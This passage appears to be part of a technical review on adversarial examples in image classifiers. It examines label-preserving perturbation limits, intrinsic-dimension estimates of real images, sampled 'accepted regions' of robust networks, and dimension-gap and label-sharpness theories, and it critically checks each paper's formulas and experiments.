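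The better evidence comes from 17 other robust classifiers that were not used to make the pictures. They agreed with participants 67.3% of the time, while participants agreed with each other 81.3% of the time. The pictures were chosen because they divide robust classifiers, so the gap would probably be smaller for ordinary photographs. Reznik and colleagues also note that the pictures may not look natural, and participants could not answer "neither".

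### When an Lp ball preserves the label

Whether every image in an Lp ball keeps its label depends on the dataset and the perturbation limit. For CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the best available estimate is that attacking a robust network produces an invalid image for about 7% of the test set. This has little effect on results for ordinary classifiers. Attacks at this limit reduce their accuracy to nearly zero, but the changes that fool them barely affect people, so nearly all of those errors are genuine. Invalid images matter much more for the best robust classifiers. They account for 28% of the errors that the benchmark counted against the network of Bartoldson and colleagues.

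The ball is the same for both kinds of network. It contains images that people would label differently, but an attack on an ordinary network finds an error long before it reaches them. As classifiers improve, a growing share of the remaining errors will come from those images.

Removing the invalid images is one solution. When Bartoldson and colleagues removed them, their network's accuracy rose from 73.71% to 79.49%. But the list of invalid images depends on the network under attack, so each new classifier would need its own human check.

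A smaller limit is simpler, but it excludes some valid test images. *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries* (2026) inspects attacked CIFAR-10 images and finds no consistent L2 length at which a change makes an image ambiguous to a person. A limit that is safe for the most fragile image is therefore too strict for the others. The problem of choosing a limit is worse in training, because a classifier that learns to keep the old label on an invalid image learns a mistake.

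The images that people relabel are a difficult case for the off-manifold explanation. Gaziv and colleagues showed people altered photographs at a pixel distance of at most 30 from the originals, far closer than two real photographs usually are, and many of them looked like another animal. Nobody has measured how far these images are from the image set or asked people whether they look like photographs.

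## Comparing the dimension of real images with what a classifier accepts

Several explanations of adversarial examples rely on an estimate of the dimension of real images. Some compare it with the number of pixels, and the most ambitious one compares it with the dimension of everything a classifier accepts. Published estimates for the same dataset can differ tenfold, so these arguments may depend on the choice of estimate.

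### Sampling the accepted region

The accepted region of a class contains every input that a classifier assigns to that class with high confidence, whether or not it looks like anything to a person. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli call it the network's perceptual manifold in their March 2026 preprint. On CIFAR-10 they require a confidence above 0.9, and they sample the region as follows:

1. Start from pure noise, with every pixel value drawn evenly and independently between 0 and 1.
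2. Compute how the log of the confidence in the chosen class would change with each pixel value.
3. Move the pixels a step in the direction that raises the confidence fastest, and clip any value that leaves the range from 0 to 1.
4. Repeat until the confidence passes the threshold, and keep the result.

The comparison uses two estimates of dimension, the participation ratio, which measures how many axes the variance spreads over, and the neighbour-based TwoNN estimate. Both were computed for up to a million samples from the region the classifier accepts, and for real images. For an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, the participation ratio of the accepted region was about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072. For real images, the participation ratio was about 10 and the TwoNN estimate was about 24.

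The contrast was as large on ImageNet, where they lowered the threshold to 0.8. The accepted regions of an ordinary ResNet-50 had a participation ratio of over 130,000 out of 150,528, against about 20 for the photographs of one class. They found similar values for CLIP, a model that scores how well an image matches a text. As a control, they sampled images that CLIP matches to a string of random letters. These looked like noise, and so did the samples for "a photo of a bedroom".

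Salvatore and colleagues argue that volume typically grows exponentially with dimension, so a network accepts exponentially more inputs as cats than people do. The cat region then fills so much of pixel space that a small change can move any photograph of a dog into it. In their explanation, an adversarial example can still be in the set of real images. They count this as an advantage because Stutz and colleagues also found errors within that set.

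The account predicts that more robust networks have accepted regions of lower dimension. Across 18 CIFAR-10 networks with robust accuracies from 0% to over 70%, dimension fell as robustness rose. In a network with 43% robust accuracy, the participation ratios ranged from 1,397 for dogs to 3,016 for frogs. In one with 71%, they were 140 for horses, 133 for dogs and 80 for deer. A person could recognise the animal only in samples from the regions with the lowest ratios. Even the most robust networks had an average dimension of about 250, or about 150 by TwoNN, and Salvatore and colleagues think this is why adversarial examples remain unsolved. They also found that dimension fell as robustness rose on ImageNet.

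### The distance formula

The second prediction is that any point lies farther from an accepted region of lower dimension. To see how much farther, Salvatore and colleagues model the region as a filled ellipsoid with d dimensions, centred at a random point of the pixel cube. A value drawn evenly between 0 and 1 has a variance of 1/12, so the difference between a random starting image and a random centre has a variance of 1/6 in every direction. The D − d directions outside the ellipsoid contribute (D − d)/6 to the squared distance. Along the other d directions, the starting image is typically √(d/6) from the centre, and the ellipsoid covers part of that. The expected squared distance is therefore roughly

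(D − d)/6 + max(0, √(d/6) − R)²

where R is the root-mean-square length of the ellipsoid's semi-axes.

For a ten-dimensional region in CIFAR-10's 3,072 dimensions, the first term is 510 and the second is at most 1.7. The formula cannot exceed D/6, or 512, for any d and R. The measured squared distances from noise were about 600 for the regions of lowest dimension. This is consistent with the formula because gradient ascent finds a point in the region but not necessarily the nearest one, so the measured distances are upper limits on the distance to the region.

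At the high end, where d = 3,060, the first term is only 2, so the result depends on R. If the region spreads as widely as the starting noise, R² is about 3,060/12, or 255, and the second term is 44. The formula then gives a squared distance of about 46, but the measured distances fell towards zero. The mismatch comes from assuming a random centre. Samples that began as noise are centred on mid-grey, and a grey centre lowers the prediction to about 1. But it would also halve the prediction at the low end to about 256, so no single choice of centre fits both ends.

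The formula also predicts attacks poorly. The longest change allowed within 8/255 on CIFAR-10 has a squared length of 3. For a region of dimension 250, the formula gives a squared length of at least 470, so no attack within 8/255 should succeed against the most robust networks, but such attacks still fool them on more than a quarter of the test images. An attacker starts from a photograph that may already be near a decision boundary, and only has to change the predicted class, not reach a confidence of 0.9 in a new one.

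### What plain noise would score

A classifier's confidence varies continuously with the pixels, so if it is above 0.9 for one image, it is also above 0.9 for all images close enough to that one. The accepted region therefore extends in all 3,072 directions around each of its points, and its dimension in the strict sense is 3,072 for every network, robust or not. Figures such as 3,060 and 250 instead measure how widely the samples spread, which may be due to where the sampling began.

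The participation ratio of untouched noise is easy to predict. Its true value is D, since the variance is equal in all directions, but with N samples some directions seem to vary more than others by chance, and the measured value is about

D / (1 + D/N)

With a million samples, this is 3,063 for D = 3,072 and about 131,000 for ImageNet's 150,528 dimensions. Both almost exactly match what Salvatore and colleagues report for ordinary networks. A rougher calculation for TwoNN gives about 470 for a million noise images, and the preprint gives "at least 470" for the frog region with a participation ratio of 3,016.

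The likely reason is that a tiny change to a noise image is enough to make an ordinary network confident, so the samples are still noise when the procedure stops. Salvatore and colleagues observe that samples from such networks have the flat frequency spectrum of white noise. It is striking that a tiny change can turn any noise image into a confident "cat", but this result is about the distance from noise to images the network accepts, and the dimension figure adds little to it.

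Robust networks need larger changes, so the samples lose much of their original noise and the participation ratio falls. Dimension and distance come from the same runs, so the strong correlation between them is less of an independent test than it seems. Robust networks are also less confident in general. On ImageNet, their confidence on correctly classified photographs was typically 60% to 70%, below the 80% threshold, so most real photographs would fall outside the regions these networks accept. Some of the fall in dimension may therefore come from requiring a confidence that robust networks rarely reach. Setting each network's threshold by its typical confidence on real images would remove this effect.

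Another problem with the comparison is that the real images are photographs that someone took and put in a dataset, whereas the accepted inputs are whatever an optimiser reached from noise. A network also accepts most photographs of cats, and those have a participation ratio of about 10. People, too, accept many images that no camera would produce. Suppose CIFAR-10 pixel values vary around their average with a standard deviation of 0.25, and that this variation is spread over 10 axes. Adding noise with the same standard deviation raises the participation ratio to about 40. Halving the contrast and adding noise with a standard deviation of 0.2 raises it to about 120, and people would probably still recognise many of the pictures.

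A set can also be widely spread but have little volume. Tiny balls scattered throughout the cube would have a participation ratio close to 3,072 but fill almost none of it. Counting how often a network confidently accepts random images, without any optimisation, would measure the volume more directly, unless the share is too small to detect.

Salvatore and colleagues find that participation ratios for CIFAR-10 level off as the number of samples approaches a million, so a shortage of samples doesn't explain the trend across networks. They also find that CLIP confidently matches noise to a prompt of random letters, though this suggests that the samples depend little on which concept the prompt names. When they measured distances from photographs of other classes instead of from noise, the distances were slightly shorter and closely tracked those from noise, which supports the finding about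 distance. Starting from photographs would probably alter the dimension greatly, however, because the changes needed for an ordinary network to accept them as another class would be so small that the photographs would keep their low participation ratio.

At least one reply has appeared, a critical blog post whose writer reran both estimators. Starting from images of a single uniform colour instead of noise, the writer got a participation ratio of about 3 and a TwoNN estimate of about 13 for the accepted inputs. A uniform colour has three free numbers, so these estimates fit the idea that the samples inherit the dimension of their starting points. The writer also got both estimators to return about 250 for images that people would accept, by adding noise. These results are informal and have no full write-up, but they agree with the calculations above.

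The recognisable horses, dogs and deer are harder to dismiss, because only networks with high robust accuracy produced them from noise. What these networks accept has moved closer in some respect to what people accept, even if the participation ratio is a poor measure of how much.

### Slicing the region from a photograph

In an earlier study, *What does a deep neural network confidently perceive?*, Fort, Cubuk and colleagues (2022) avoided the noisy start. They took a training image of one class, laid a random flat slice of pixel space through it and searched the slice for an input that the network assigned to another class with a probability of 50%. Two flat sets in D dimensions generally meet if their dimensions add up to at least D, so if a slice needs n dimensions before the search reliably succeeds, the accepted region has an effective dimension of about D − n. On CIFAR-10, this estimate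 was above 3,000 for every class, and retraining the network from a new random initialization gave similar values.

The result of this method depends on how large the region looks from the photograph, so it too is not a measure of dimension in the strict sense. If the region is everything on one side of a flat boundary, almost any line through the photograph will eventually cross into it, so the method gives 3,071 however far away the boundary is (assuming that pixel values may leave their usual range). A solid ball extends in all directions, but if its centre lies two radii from the photograph, the method gives only about a quarter of D, or 768.

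Fort and colleagues found that networks with higher-dimensional regions were more robust to random noise and to 15 kinds of image corruption. The dimension was also higher with wider networks and larger training sets, and training on shuffled labels lowered it. Combining several networks was the exception because it improved accuracy but reduced the dimension.

Only one of the two studies tested adversarial robustness, so they don't contradict each other directly. Their measures also differ in ways that could produce opposite trends. A distant region can still look large from a photograph, which keeps the slice figure high, but samples that start from noise must travel far to reach it, which lowers their participation ratio. Adversarially trained networks might well have regions that are large and distant. Applying both methods to the same networks would show whether they do. Until then,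 it seems unsafe to say that robustness requires a low-dimensional accepted region without naming the measurement method.

### The gap between pixels and intrinsic dimension

Another argument compares the dimension of the images, d, with the number of pixels, D. Haldar, Xing and Song (2024), in *Effect of Ambient-Intrinsic Dimension Gap on Adversarial Vulnerability*, call D − d the dimension gap and describe it as the root cause of off-manifold attacks. They report these estimates of d, using five neighbours for the Levina-Bickel estimator.

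| Dataset | Pixels, D | Local principal component analysis | Levina-Bickel | TwoNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 784 | 38 | 13.4 | 14.9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | 9 | 27.7 | 31.7 |

The estimators disagree on which dataset has the higher dimension. The TwoNN estimate for CIFAR-10 is also almost three times the 11 that Pope and colleagues got with the same estimator. But Haldar and colleagues' argument requires only that every estimate is far below D.

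Their theory concerns two-layer networks and data in clusters. Each cluster lies near a flat d-dimensional piece, which is shifted as a whole by a small random offset in pixel space. In the disc example, suppose the offset gives all the small discs one faint, fixed background pattern and all the large discs another. The patterns have nothing to do with size, but they help to separate the training images, so the network gives them some weight. An attacker can then add the large discs' pattern to a small disc, and the network may misclassify it even though a person still sees a small disc.

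Haldar and colleagues prove that a fully trained network of this kind classifies new images from the clusters correctly with high probability and yet has such weaknesses. If the offsets have the size that their assumptions allow, the largest pixel change that an off-manifold attack needs is at most proportional to

√(d × D × log(2(D − d))) / (D − d)

which shrinks towards zero as D grows with d held fixed. The attack spreads over more and more pixels, so each one needs to change less. The limit on the attack's total L2 length levels off instead of vanishing.

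To test this, they added a grey border to MNIST digits, which raises D without changing d. A three-pixel border raises D from 784 to 1,156. Wider borders made the classifier easier to fool. For attacks that limit the largest pixel change, this is partly automatic, because the attacker gets more pixels to change. The L2 results are better evidence. The L2 attack length needed to fool the classifier fell as the border widened and then levelled off, as the theory predicts.

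The choice of grey may matter, though. In the theory, the weight that a neuron gives to a pixel is a weighted sum of that pixel's values in the training images. A border with the value 0.5 therefore receives weight, and an attacker can exploit it. A black border has the value 0 in every image and would receive no weight, although it would widen the gap just as much. The experiment used convolutional networks, which apply the same weights at every position, so this prediction may not hold exactly. Still, the theory implies that what the training images contain in the extra dimensions matters, not only how many there are.

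On ImageNet photographs of dogs and churches, raising the resolution from 64 by 64 to 320 by 320 pixels increased the input dimension D twenty-five-fold, but the Levina-Bickel estimate of intrinsic dimension rose only from 20.9 to 22.8. Networks trained at higher resolution were easier to fool under the same per-pixel limit. However, that limit allows perturbations up to five times as long in Euclidean distance at the higher resolution, so the experiment does not show how much of the added vulnerability comes from the wider gap between D and the intrinsic dimension and how much from the larger perturbations.

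Haldar and colleagues also suggest why adversarial training works. Its training images fill a ball around each photograph, and the ball has all D dimensions, so the gap is zero and off-manifold attacks should disappear. This is hard to reconcile with the robust accuracies of the best CIFAR-10 networks, which are in the low seventies percent, unless nearly all the remaining errors are on-manifold or involve images whose true class the perturbation has changed.

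### Natural and medical images

Konz and Mazurowski (2024), in *The Effect of Intrinsic Dataset Properties on Generalization*, compare four datasets of natural images with seven of radiology images, such as chest X-rays and brain scans. They relate the performance of networks trained on each dataset to the dataset's intrinsic dimension, which they estimate with the Levina-Bickel method and 20 neighbours, and its label sharpness, K. Label sharpness measures how similar two images can be while having different labels. They calculate K as 1 divided by the smallest distance between two images with different labels, among 1,000 images.

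If a network fits its training images perfectly, and neither its output nor the true label changes faster than K allows, its error on a new image is at most proportional to K times the distance to the nearest training image. With N training images, that distance shrinks like N^(−1/d), so the limit on the test loss is proportional to

K × N^(−1/d)

In Konz and Mazurowski's experiments, the test loss rose with the estimated dimension for both natural and medical images. Networks trained on medical images did worse than networks trained on equally many natural images of similar dimension. K was typically about 2.5 times as high for medical images, which makes sense because a small tumour can change the label of a scan that otherwise looks healthy. But in their formula, a higher K only shifts the curve of the log loss upwards, whereas they found that the curve was also steeper for medical images.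 K can't explain the difference in slope, and they accept that there may be other causes.

For adversarial attacks, they derived a lower limit on the distance at which the network first fails, which is proportional to 1/K and does not include the dimension. They tested six networks with a fast one-step attack. The rise in loss under attack correlated with K across the 11 datasets, but the correlation ranged from 0.77 for a ResNet-18 under the weakest attack to 0.18 for a ResNet-34 under the strongest. Some scatter is expected, because a single pair of near-duplicate images with different labels can determine K for a whole dataset.

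The weak step in the derivation is applying K to the network. K describes how fast labels change among real images, and Konz and Mazurowski state that their smoothness assumptions for real data exclude adversarially altered images. The limit on attacks requires the network to have this same smoothness everywhere in pixel space, which the off-manifold explanation denies. Their values of K also imply that the assumption fails in practice. The typical K for natural images, about 0.0001, puts the closest images with different labels about 10,000 apart. Two images of the size used could never be that far apart on the 0-to-1 pixel scale that the paper describes, but if the pixel values ran from 0 to 255, the distance rescales to about 39. On the 0-to-1 scale, a network as smooth as the labels would then need a change of about 20 to move its output halfway from one class to the other, but attacks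 with a length of at most 3 raised the loss.

### If the true dimension were ten times the estimate

A tenfold error would affect these arguments very differently.

| Quantity | At the estimate | At ten times the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Real CIFAR-10 images by TwoNN, against about 150 for the most robust networks' accepted regions | 24 | 240 |
| Gap between pixels and dimension for CIFAR-10, Haldar and colleagues | 3,044 | 2,795 |
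| Their limit on the pixel change in an off-manifold attack, relative to its present value | 1 | 3.4 |
| Factor by which the training set must grow to halve the limit on test loss, Konz and Mazurowski, for d = 26 | 2^26 | 2^260 |
| Their limit on robustness | no dimension in the formula | unchanged |

The gap between the number of pixels and the dimension of the image set hardly changes, so about nine tenths of the directions around a CIFAR-10 image would still be normal to the set. The limit on the size of off-manifold attacks becomes looser, because a network might withstand changes three times as large. But the limit for on-manifold attacks rises by almost the same factor, so the two kinds of attack compare much as before.

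The formula for test loss is far more sensitive because d is in the exponent. Doubling the number of training images lowers the limit by only 2.6% at d = 26 and by 0.27% at d = 260. With dimensions as high as 260, datasets whose dimensions differed by a factor of three would have nearly equal limits at the sizes that Konz and Mazurowski tested, so the observed differences in loss would need another explanation. Their experiments would still show that the estimated dimension predicts difficulty, as Pope and colleagues found, but the formula would not explain why.

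If TwoNN underestimates the dimension of real images, Salvatore and colleagues' contrast between real images and an ordinary network's accepted region would still hold, with the reservations about sampling already described. The participation ratio of real images is also unlikely to be wrong by a factor of ten, because it is a simple property of the variances and needs far fewer images than a neighbour-based estimate. However, their claim that the most robust networks are still exponentially far from human perception would not hold, so far as it rests on TwoNN. They treat the TwoNN figures for accepted regions as lower limits but those for real images as reliable. Neighbour-based estimates of high dimensions rise with the number of samples, and the estimates for accepted regions use up to a million samples, while CIFAR-10 has only 5,000 training photographs per class. Comparing equal numbers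 of accepted inputs and photographs would remove that bias, though not the effect of starting from noise.
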